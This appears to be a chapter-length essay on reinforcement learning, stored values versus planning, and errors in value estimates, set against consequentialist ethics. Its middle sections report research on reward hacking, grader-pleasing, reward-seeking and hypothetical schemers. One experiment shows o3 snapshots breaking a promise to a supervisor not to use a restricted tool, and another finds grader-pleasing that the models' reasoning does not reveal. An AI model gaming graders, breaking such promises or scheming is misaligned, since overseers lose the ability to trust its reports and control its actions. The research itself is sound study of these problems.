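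MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 for board games and Atari games, plans with a model it learns. One network turns the current observation into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third estimates how valuable an internal state is and which actions look promising. Before each move, MuZero tries out sequences of actions in this model and adds the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the state where each sequence ends. It searches further along the sequences that look best, then chooses a move according to how often the search visited it. The model predicts a single next state for each action, so MuZero does not list possible outcomes with their probabilities. A risk such as ice would have to show up as a lower estimated value. A later version, Stochastic MuZero, also branches on chance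 events.

Dreamer, another agent from 2019, also learns a model but uses it only to generate imagined experience for training a policy network. That network then chooses actions without looking ahead. An agent's behaviour can therefore result from predicted consequences even if the agent doesn't look ahead when it acts.

The robots behave alike until something changes. Suppose the city closes the footbridge and the customer moves away, so that a delivery earns nothing, and the robot learns this at the depot. Staying there is now worth 0 and taking the road is worth −1. A planner that enters the news into its model stays put. The robot with stored values still has a value of 8 for the road, so it sets off. If it keeps learning with a learning rate of 0.1, the first trip leaves the 8 unchanged, because the door still has a stored value of 10 when the robot arrives. The robot makes 37 trips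 before the road's stored value falls below zero. Unless its training included similar news, the policy network will keep going to the empty house until somebody trains it further.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran a test of this kind on rats in the early 1980s. The rats learned to press a lever for food, and later, away from the lever, they learned to associate the food with illness. Rats with moderate training pressed less when they next had access to the lever, although pressing had never made them ill. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing.

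If rewards measured everything of value, expectable consequentialism would approve of the choice all three robots originally made. Only the planner reaches that choice by applying something like the consequentialist criterion. The policy network is more like the golfer who never calculates a force, and a stored value is more like a rule of thumb. But once the robot's evidence includes the news that the customer has moved away, ignoring it is wrong by the criterion. How well a procedure satisfies the criterion therefore depends on how much the world changes after training.

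### Stored values and moral intuitions

In 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each used these designs to explain a conflict in human moral judgement. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push someone in front of it to save the same five. On Cushman's account, the reluctance comes from a stored value. Pushing people has usually led to distress, anger or punishment, so the act itself feels bad, while throwing a switch has no such history. When people plan, they instead consider the five deaths that pushing would prevent. Crockett adds that people recoil from some prospects by reflex, which can stop them from thinking a plan through.

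Suppose pushing has a stored value of −10 because past pushes ended badly, and standing still has a stored value of 0. An agent that looks up these values stands still. A planner that counts deaths assigns −1 to pushing and −5 to standing still, so it pushes. On this mapping, the stored values of reinforcement learning correspond to the intuitions people usually call deontological, and only planning resembles consequentialist judgement, which is close to the reverse of Roff's claim.

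Cushman and colleagues had already found some physiological evidence in 2012 that people are averse to harmful acts themselves, not only to their outcomes. They asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as hitting an experimenter's fake leg with a hammer. People's blood vessels constricted more than when they watched somebody else do it or made similar harmless movements, although they knew that the act would hurt nobody. A reaction to the outcome alone should not have depended on who held the hammer. The experiment does not show that people acquired this aversion from rewards and punishments.

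Few people have pushed anyone to their death, so any stored value for that action must generalize from milder experiences or from what people see and hear about others. Alisabeth Ayars objected in 2016 that people learn to avoid many actions that have hurt them without coming to think those actions immoral, so a moral judgement must require something besides a bad stored value. A large enough gain can also outweigh a stored value, just as it could outweigh the delivery robot's penalty for lying, but a deontologist may refuse to push someone, whatever the alternative.

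Planning does not make an agent a consequentialist either. Someone who plans a route across town to keep a promise is predicting outcomes in order to fulfil a duty. The psychological mapping therefore better describes how agents choose than which moral theory they follow. The person who refuses to push may have learned to refuse from thousands of consequences, just as a rule consequentialist would recommend rules for their good effects, but the stored value leaves out the effect of pushing on this occasion.

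### Turner's argument about reward

Unlike with stored values or a planner, nobody can read off what a policy network aims at, if anything. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against the assumption, made in much early writing on AI risk, that an agent trained with reward would aim at reward. His argument applies at least to agents trained by policy gradient methods such as PPO.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The update rule uses the reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Early in training, these are likely to be about trash, such as "if there is trash nearby, pick it up", so training produces a robot that steers towards tidy rooms. If the robot later discovers that the button causes the updates, it still has no reason to press the button itself, because the resulting updates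 would make it care more about the button and less about trash, and fewer rooms would end up tidy.

Theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest expected return, but they assume that the agent tries every action often enough. Turner points out that a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that the agent seeks reward either, just as evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success without making that everyone's aim. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

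*Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the metric of success that shapes an agent and the states the agent tries to bring about. Once training ends, the metric no longer shapes the agent, but the agent still tries to bring about those states. People keep learning throughout life, so in them both processes happen at the same time.

None of this shows that the robot ignores consequences. It might choose its route by predicting which room will end up tidiest, which would make it a consequentialist about tidiness. Turner's argument is about whether the agent values reward itself, so it bears most directly on Roff's comparison with hedonism.

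One reply is that Turner generalizes from the wrong algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. MuZero, for example, adds up predicted rewards before every move. Turner had limited the argument to agents that do not plan with a model, and suggested that what matters is how much of an agent's computation is search at the moment of choice. Gwern seems to be right about planners that explicitly predict rewards, though such a planner maximizes its own prediction of reward, which may differ from the signal its trainers would send.

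Language models are a more serious problem for the argument. Turner expected thoughts about trash to come before thoughts about reward, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it already has thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. The remaining, narrower prediction is that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task and interferes with the reward signal to get it.

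*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows for both trained agents that weigh consequences and ones that don't. It predicts that training will strengthen any pattern of computation whose behaviour causes that pattern to gain influence. An agent that wants reward does well by this standard, and so does a schemer, which has some long-term aim and behaves well in training to keep its influence. A patchwork of narrow motives can do equally well, and these may include prohibitions and rote habits, such as closing every bracket one opens. If the patchwork covers every situation in training, return alone cannot distinguish it from a consequentialist. In new situations, an agent with a general motive has an advantage because it can find high-reward actions for which no habit exists yet. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model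 leaves out an agent's reflection on its motives, which could change them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the rat one on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the process that scores its output, and observed whether the model's behaviour changed.

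The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python), while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks. If comprehensions appear in 70 per cent of the first copy's programs and 20 per cent of the second's, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. The researchers taught the preferences through training because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognize that it is being tested.

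They applied this method to snapshots from a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to rise as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. In a further test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. It broke the promise this often:

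| Snapshot | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot responded much more strongly to information about what earns reward. It adjusted to a consequence it had read about but not experienced, which counts against the idea that training had given it only fixed habits. In separate tests, two snapshots openly reasoned about the grader in 30–32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42 per cent, so reading a model's reasoning would miss some cases.

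A model following a simpler rule, "do what graders like", would also show a large gap without weighing consequences. The documents told the model which behaviour graders reward, so the test cannot show whether it would respond to the size or probability of a reward, as an agent that maximized expected return would. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side of this dispute thinks that Anthropic's Opus models act more like agents obeying "an overpowering urge" than agents pursuing a user's satisfaction.

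The method also does not reveal whether a model values approval in itself or wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Only valuing approval in itself would resemble hedonism. Roff's main evidence for hedonism was reward hacking, but in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) the same researchers explain that hacking does not require any thought about reward. For example, a model may have learned to skip difficult software tests as a narrow habit. Still, hacking and reward-seeking often occur together. When another group trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, the model's average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points, though the gap changed far less in a hacking version of Kimi K2.5.

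*Comment on measuring reward seeking by instilling* suggests that developers train models on so many kinds of tasks that ideas about graders are likely to be useful in some of them, and that training then strengthens those ideas. This explanation fits the argument about general motives.

### Preferences over lotteries

A language model is itself a policy network, but it can write out its reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning it may predict what each option would lead to, and the text becomes input for what it writes next. It can therefore plan in words without a separate planner like MuZero's.

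In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models complied more often with the axioms behind expected utility theory when they reasoned before choosing. With its reasoning switched on, a small model, Qwen3-4B, came close to maximizing expected value, which would mean preferring a 10 per cent chance of \$100 to a certain \$5. But it usually preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown chance, although the two options had the same expected value. And when the prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Reasoning moved the model towards the consequentialist procedure, but a prompt could still easily make it abandon that procedure.

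Models can also have preferences that fit expected utility without doing any visible calculation. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 models which they preferred in pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. It repeated the questions with the options swapped and fitted a utility to each outcome. The larger models rarely had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and the rate was below 1 per cent for the largest.

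They then added lotteries, such as an even chance of a parrot. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

Another experiment tested something closer to the value functions of reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that could both lead to either of two endings. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a start with a 70 per cent chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7, and one with a 20 per cent chance should be worth 0.2. The larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better. The fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead,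 which suggests that the models were drawing on their knowledge of cause and effect. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

These preferences differ from expected return in one way, which is how they discount delay. Return discounts rewards by the same factor $\gamma$ at each step, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, discounted money hyperbolically, so each further month of delay mattered less. Suppose an agent values a sum due in $n$ months by dividing it by $1 + 0.1n$. It prefers \$100 now to \$108 in a month, which it values at about \$98. It also prefers \$108 in 13 months (valued at about \$47) to \$100 in 12 months (about \$45), and no constant $\gamma$ produces both choices.

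Later work is mixed on how coherent such preferences are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested six axioms and found few circular preferences in the models it studied. The models did worst on the principle that adding a third option should not affect the choice between the other two. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a described person would pay for things. Someone who would pay \$12 for a mug and \$5 for a pen should be willing to pay \$7 to exchange the pen for the mug. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function well. However, a model could be bad at judging other people's preferences and still have consistent preferences of its own. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites research on models' actual choices that found only moderate coherence.

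Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, raise a more basic doubt: a coherent ranking may have no influence on what a model does elsewhere. They first reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models, correctly predicting about 94 per cent of choices they had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of a particular group of people. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared the entries:

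| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models ranked outcomes consistently when asked, but the ranking didn't carry over to a writing task. An agent that weighed consequences would work harder for the outcome it preferred, and the models evidently could do better work, since a plea for effort improved it. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but then the harmful outcomes should have made no difference either. The simplest explanation is that particular wording, such as encouragement or a mention of harm, set off a learned response. That would be closer to a policy network's habits than to a planner's comparison of outcomes.

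### Reasons, rules and harm

The reasons a model gives for a moral choice do not establish how it made that choice. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. They used another model to sort the reasons given into 16 types, half consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and half deontological, such as treating everyone equally. They then subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones.

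The difference was 0.23 when models decided first and explained afterwards, and 0.05 when they reasoned first. Samway and colleagues describe reasoning before a decision as generally deontological, but on this average it was still very slightly consequentialist. Models that reasoned first also chose the larger group more often, even though the reasons they gave were less consequentialist. This is partly because deontological reasons can also favour the larger group. Models that appealed more to the equal worth of every life also tended to save more lives.

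Five of six models trained to reason at length gave more consequentialist reasons than similar ordinary models, and all six saved more people. Samway and colleagues tentatively credit reinforcement learning, but the largest shift towards consequentialist reasons was in a small Llama model that had learned by copying the output of DeepSeek's R1, without reinforcement learning of its own. The researchers also gave the two groups different instructions, asking only the ordinary models to think step by step.

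These dilemmas present the deaths as certain, so they cannot show whether a model would judge Alice by the crash or by what she could have foreseen. People who evaluate models face the same choice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) objects to scoring a model's decisions by their outcomes, since a sensible decision can score badly through luck or because the scorer had different information. It proposes assessing choices by subjective expected utility, which uses the decision maker's own probabilities and values. This standard is closer to belief-relative than evidence-relative, because a model with unreasonable beliefs could still score well.

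Most tests of moral behaviour also have trouble separating respect for rules from concern about consequences, because following the rule usually does less harm than breaking it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports a set of 264 scenarios in which following the rule does more harm. A model must get approval before acting, but if it waits, someone who is absent will soon suffer a loss. The model can wait, contact the approver, or openly break the rule to prevent the loss, gaining nothing itself. Contacting the approver follows the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss. In these scenarios, the models' restraint was in line with following the rule, not with avoiding harm.

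Such restraint resembles omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (2026) gives the example of a model that advises going ahead with an operation already scheduled but would not advise scheduling the same operation. On Cushman's account, both patterns would result from a bad value attached to the act. But a model that considered the wider effects of ignoring approval rules might also wait, because an AI that breaks them whenever it expects to do good will sometimes be wrong. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the size and probability of the loss and check whether the model's choice ever changes.

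## Errors in value estimates and the choices they distort

An agent that compares the expected values of its options will still choose badly if its estimates of those values are wrong. Some errors come from having little or no data about an action. Others arise even when the agent has data about every action, including one that comes from picking the action with the highest estimate.

### The highest of ten estimates

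Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions whose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It has tried each action a few times to estimate its value. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so every estimate is unbiased. The robot picks the action with the highest estimate.

An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and usually both are partly true. The estimates have a variance of 2, and the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Half of the variance comes from the true values and half from the errors, so the true value of the chosen action averages only half that, or 1.09.

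Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The size of the disappointment depends on how close the options are. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors have a variance of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. If one option is far better than the rest, it has the highest estimate whatever the errors are, so that estimate is right on average. A correction published in 2007 changed the figures from one of their simulations, but the disappointment still shrank as the true values moved apart.

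Bayes' rule provides the remedy. If $x$ is the estimate, $v$ the true value, and $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ the variances of the true values and the errors, then

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,x = \frac{x}{2}.$$

Once the robot halves its estimates, the highest one averages 1.09, which matches the average true value of the chosen action. Each halved estimate is an expected value given the robot's evidence, so it stays right on average whichever action the robot picks using that evidence. The curse therefore affects agents that maximize raw estimates, but it would not affect an agent that maximized expected value in the expectable consequentialist's sense.

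Halving all ten estimates leaves their order unchanged, so here the robot makes the same choice but expects a lower return. The choice can change if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one action has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4, and another has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1. Bayes' rule shrinks the first to 0.6 and the second to 1, so the second is better. The choice can also change if the robot has a safe alternative. If its top estimate is 2.18, the robot should accept a guaranteed 1.5 instead, because the halved estimate is only 1.09, but it will refuse if it uses the uncorrected estimate.

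To shrink its estimates correctly, the robot has to know how much the true values vary. It can get a rough idea from the estimates themselves. If the estimates have a variance of about 2 and the errors account for 1, the true values have a variance of about 1. Statisticians do this more carefully with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, the method that Smith and Winkler used, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post about their paper.

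### How bootstrapping spreads the error

Q-learning's target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, contains the highest of several estimates, so it tends to be too high. Bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states.

Imagine a long row of states with ten actions in each. Every action is truly worth 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each estimate has its own error with a variance of 1. In the last state, the highest estimate averages 1.54. In the state before it, every target already contains 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 of pure error, and the agent again takes the highest of ten noisy numbers, so the average rises to about 2.92. If $m_k$ is the average overestimate $k$ states from the end, then

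$$m_{k+1} = 1.54 + 0.9\,m_k.$$

Ten states from the end it is about 10, and it approaches 15.4 as the row gets longer.

If the agent stores a separate value estimate for each state-action pair and gradually lowers its learning rate, the errors average out and Q-learning converges on the correct values. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so its errors can persist. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) identified systematic overestimation of values as a main reason why attempts to combine Q-learning with such networks often failed. They derived conditions under which learning should fail, and their experiments supported the theory.

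Overestimates can change the ranking of actions because they are larger where there are more options or noisier data. An equal overestimate everywhere would leave the ranking intact and do no harm. Suppose the delivery robot can go to a house where its only option is worth exactly 8, or to a market where it has ten options, each truly worth 7 but estimated with errors of variance 1. Q-learning estimates the market's value at about 8.54, so the robot goes there instead of to the house.

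van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, introduced an algorithm that keeps two sets of estimates, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, learned from different experiences. When it updates $Q_A$, it uses $Q_A$ to select the next action and $Q_B$ to value it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

When $Q_A$ overestimates an action by chance, the separate errors in $Q_B$ do not tend to inflate that action's value too. With two independent sets of estimates for the ten actions in the first example, the action that $Q_A$ puts at 2.18 would get an average of 1.09 from $Q_B$, which is correct for that action. However, the best of the ten is worth 1.54 on average, so the method underestimates what a perfectly informed agent could achieve. Van Hasselt showed that such underestimation can happen but also proved that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy.

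Overestimation was a practical problem in DQN, DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games from screen images. In 2015, DeepMind researchers compared DQN's value estimates with the returns it went on to collect. The estimates were consistently too high, and in two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the overestimates grew. Using separate networks to select and value actions reduced the problem and raised the median score over 49 games from about 93 to 115, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

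An agent that controls motors chooses from a continuous range of actions, so it cannot list them all and take the maximum. Training instead moves its policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. TD3, which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values in the target. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the lower value is on average 0.56 too low. An underestimate is less dangerous than an overestimate because the policy tends to avoid actions that the critics underrate, so the error spreads less. TD3 also updates the policy less often than the critics, which gives their estimates time to settle. Taking the lower of two values has since become routine in robotics and simulated control.

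### Critics that cannot tell good steps from bad

Critics for language models usually estimate the return of the current policy without taking a maximum over actions, so they don't have this bias, but they have other faults. For a maths problem with a reward of 1 or 0, the value of a half-finished solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Researchers can measure this probability by having the model complete the same beginning many times.

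In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured the value of each reasoning step by averaging the results of 256 completions. The critic became more accurate during training, but even at its best only 65 per cent of its values were within 0.05 of the measured ones. Averaging nine fresh completions brought 70 to 90 per cent of estimates within that range. They also sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

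Yet the critic scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in its target that a critic accounts for. A critic can score this well simply by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves half of its problems with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and each step raises or lowers the probability by 0.1. A critic that always outputs 0.8 for the easy problems and 0.2 for the hard ones explains 90 per cent of the variance in the true values, but it cannot tell a good step from a bad one.

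Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found much the same pattern. As a solution proceeded, its measured value often jumped while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat or even moved in the wrong direction. They partly blame the way critics learn. At each of the $T$ tokens in an answer, training compares the critic's value $v_t$ with the same final reward $R$. With $\bar v$ as the average of the critic's values, the loss splits into two parts:

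$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second part penalizes any variation within an answer. For example, if the true values at two points are 0.3 and 0.9 and the answer is correct, a critic that outputs exactly those values has a loss of 0.25, while one that outputs 0.6 both times has a loss of 0.16. Over enough answers, accurate values would still give the lowest loss, because the average outcome from each point minimizes the expected loss. But a critic is rarely trained on the same half-finished answer twice. Neighbouring points in an answer also share nearly all their text, so training on them changes the critic's weights in similar ways. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated points per answer, its errors within answers fell by 11 to 36 per cent, depending on how far the answer had progressed.

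Larger critics do not solve the problem. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed model, and the errors were about the same at every size. A standard critic produces its number in a single pass through the network, and results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions require more sequential computation than that. Shan and colleagues therefore built a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a number. They tested how often each kind of critic picked the best of several continuations:

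| Continuations | Chance | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The improvement in the trained policy was smaller. The policy averaged 51.9 per cent on six sets of maths problems with the reasoning critic, 50.4 per cent with a standard critic and 50.2 per cent with GRPO, which has no critic. Each round of training with the reasoning critic used about 2.1 times as much compute as with a standard critic. GPT-5, a much stronger model generally, predicted success less accurately than the trained critic, which had 8 billion parameters. An accurate value estimate depends on how capable the model that will finish the answer is, and GPT-5 had little information about that.

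### When errors break training

A poor critic matters more when training relies on it more. In PPO, a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls this reliance. When $\lambda$ is 1, the advantage of a token is the actual return minus the critic's estimate. Lower values rely more on the critic's estimates for later tokens, which reduces noise but adds the critic's bias. At the common setting of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about 0.006 for a token 100 places before the end, so the critic determines most of what the model learns about the early part of a long answer.

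*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces a failure in PPO training to errors in the critic's value estimates. Developers often started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score only complete answers and gave low scores to incomplete ones. Early tokens therefore seemed to improve the answer whatever their content. The model's answers grew shorter until it stopped reasoning at length, and it solved only 5.6 per cent of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The researchers then trained the critic in advance on answers from a fixed policy, always using the actual outcome as its target. With these changes the model solved 41.9 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for GRPO.

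In the same experiments, the policy itself did best with $\lambda$ at 0.99. With $\lambda$ at 1, when it relied only on actual returns, it solved 29.4 per cent of problems, so a little bootstrapping from a decent critic helped more than the bias hurt. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined these methods with several others and reached 60 per cent on AIME problems. The score fell to 11 per cent without advance training of the critic, and to 33 per cent when the critic's targets contained bootstrapped estimates.

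A critic that learns from its own estimates can also look much better than it is. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, describe one whose explained variance rapidly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The critic's targets included its own earlier predictions, so it could match the targets easily without predicting actual rewards well. Another critic predicted values below 0 or above 1, although the only possible rewards were 0 and 1. Training became more stable when Qi and colleagues restricted predictions to the possible range and used actual outcomes as targets. When explained variance is negative, subtracting the critic's estimate adds noise to the advantage, as *T1* (2026) points out in describing the training of agents that work in a computer terminal.

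### Whether developers still use critics

Some developers who gave up critics for GRPO have since returned to them. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a critic that the Chinese company Z.ai used to train GLM-5.2, a large open model. The method updates the critic twice for each policy update, so that the value estimates keep up with the model's changing behaviour. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. It switched because the new model's tasks ran so long that the developers split each attempt into pieces, which made it hard to average over a group of attempts. SemiAnalysis lists the same method among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

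Critic-free training also continues. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) kept it stable for thousands of updates with only one attempt per prompt. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning problems, while a simplified version of Hou and colleagues' method did better on tasks where an agent acts over several turns. The companies with the strongest closed models publish few such details.

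Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, explain these mixed results with more than 1,200 training runs. A critic makes updates less noisy but can point them in a slightly wrong direction. Larger batches average out noise but leave the bias as it is. Wei and colleagues measure how well an update from a batch of $B$ attempts matches the ideal direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and approximate the average by

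$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Here $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the match without noise. Suppose a method with a critic has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and one without a critic has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1000$. With 100 attempts per batch, the match is 0.57 with the critic and 0.30 without it. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.80 with the critic and 0.95 without it. The two methods are equal at 1,500 attempts.

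The training runs mostly followed this pattern. PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew, sooner when PPO bootstrapped heavily. For agents working in a terminal, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. With batches of 2,048, the methods performed equally well, and GRPO needed less computation.

### Bob's mistake and Don's

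The robot discussed earlier refuses a certain 1.5 because it estimates another action at 2.18, when on its evidence that action is worth 1.09. The refusal is right relative to what the robot in effect believes but wrong relative to its evidence. Bob made a similar mistake when he served the rotten meat, if the visible rot counts as part of his evidence. An agent that acts on biased estimates therefore meets at best a belief-relative standard. A policy network may not meet even that standard, because the unsupported belief was its critic's and the network may have only the habits that the critic's errors produced.

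A defender of such agents might reply that nobody can compute exact expected values, so we can expect only the best available estimate. This is partly right. Mason's reasonable agent need not be perfectly rational, and everyone would fail a standard that required the exact probability of completing every half-finished proof. But if whatever estimate an agent ends up with counts as the best available, then Bob did nothing wrong either, and the evidence-relative standard has become a belief-relative one.

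A sensible limit is whether the agent could have got a better estimate from the same data with an effort worth making. Halving an estimate takes one multiplication, and keeping a critic's predictions between 0 and 1 takes almost no computation. An agent that lacks such simple corrections resembles Bob, who only had to look. Running 256 completions for every step of every answer is more like sending each hamburger to a laboratory. A critic that cannot represent the right values however long it trains is closer to Don, who knew too little about food to recognize the danger in the meat.

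A robot that repeatedly expects a return of 2.18 and gets about 1.09 has evidence that its estimates are too high, so the error becomes less excusable the longer this continues. DQN's overestimates could be detected in the same way, by comparing them with the returns it collected. A critic can miss such a discrepancy if its target consists largely of its own earlier predictions, because it compares its estimates with little else.

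Unlike Bob, a Q-learner cannot decide to look harder, because its designers chose its update rule. This may excuse the agent without making its act right. Since the robot's evidence favoured the certain 1.5, an expectable consequentialist can call its refusal wrong but blameless, as some utilitarians do with Alice's act.

In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that allows for an agent's limits without excusing every error. An agent is "bounded optimal" if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in expectation. The robot that acts on its raw estimates fails this test whenever it has a good safe alternative, because a program that halved those estimates would run on the same machine and choose better. A biased critic can still pass. In most of Wei and colleagues' comparisons with small batches, PPO, which uses a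 critic, produced a better policy than GRPO, which does not, so a developer with little computing power may do best to train on estimates that are somewhat wrong.

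## Values for actions the data do not cover

In the examples so far, the robot had tried every action at least a few times before comparing them. Often, though, an agent has to value an action that its data cover thinly or not at all, called an off-distribution action. If the agent keeps its values in a table, the entry for an untried action stays at whatever number the programmer put there. A neural network computes a number from its weights, as it does for familiar actions, and one cannot tell from the number alone that it is a guess. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that networks are known for overconfident predictions for such actions.

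### A speed nobody has tried

Suppose a delivery robot has to learn from a log of past trips how fast to drive. Its top speed is 10 kilometres per hour, but on every logged trip it drove at 4 and earned a reward of 8. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, driving at 4 forever is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. For simplicity, suppose the network estimates the value by multiplying the speed by a single weight.

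After one round of training, driving at 4 has a value of 8, so the weight is 2 and driving at 10 has a value of 20. At 10, the robot would actually tip over at the first corner. But Q-learning's target includes the highest value available at the next step, so the new target for driving at 4 is 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 26. Fitting that target raises the weight to 6.5 and the value of driving at 10 to 65. In the next two rounds, the value of driving at 4 rises to 66.5 and then about 158, and it keeps growing without limit.

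The network fits its targets perfectly in every round, so the problem does not show up in the training loss. More trips at 4 would not fix it, though they would have averaged out the noise discussed in the previous section. With many untried actions, some estimates would be too low, but taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

A robot that could drive while learning would soon try 10, tip over and lower its estimate. Overestimating an unfamiliar action can even be useful in that setting, because it makes the agent explore. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data, so it cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action.

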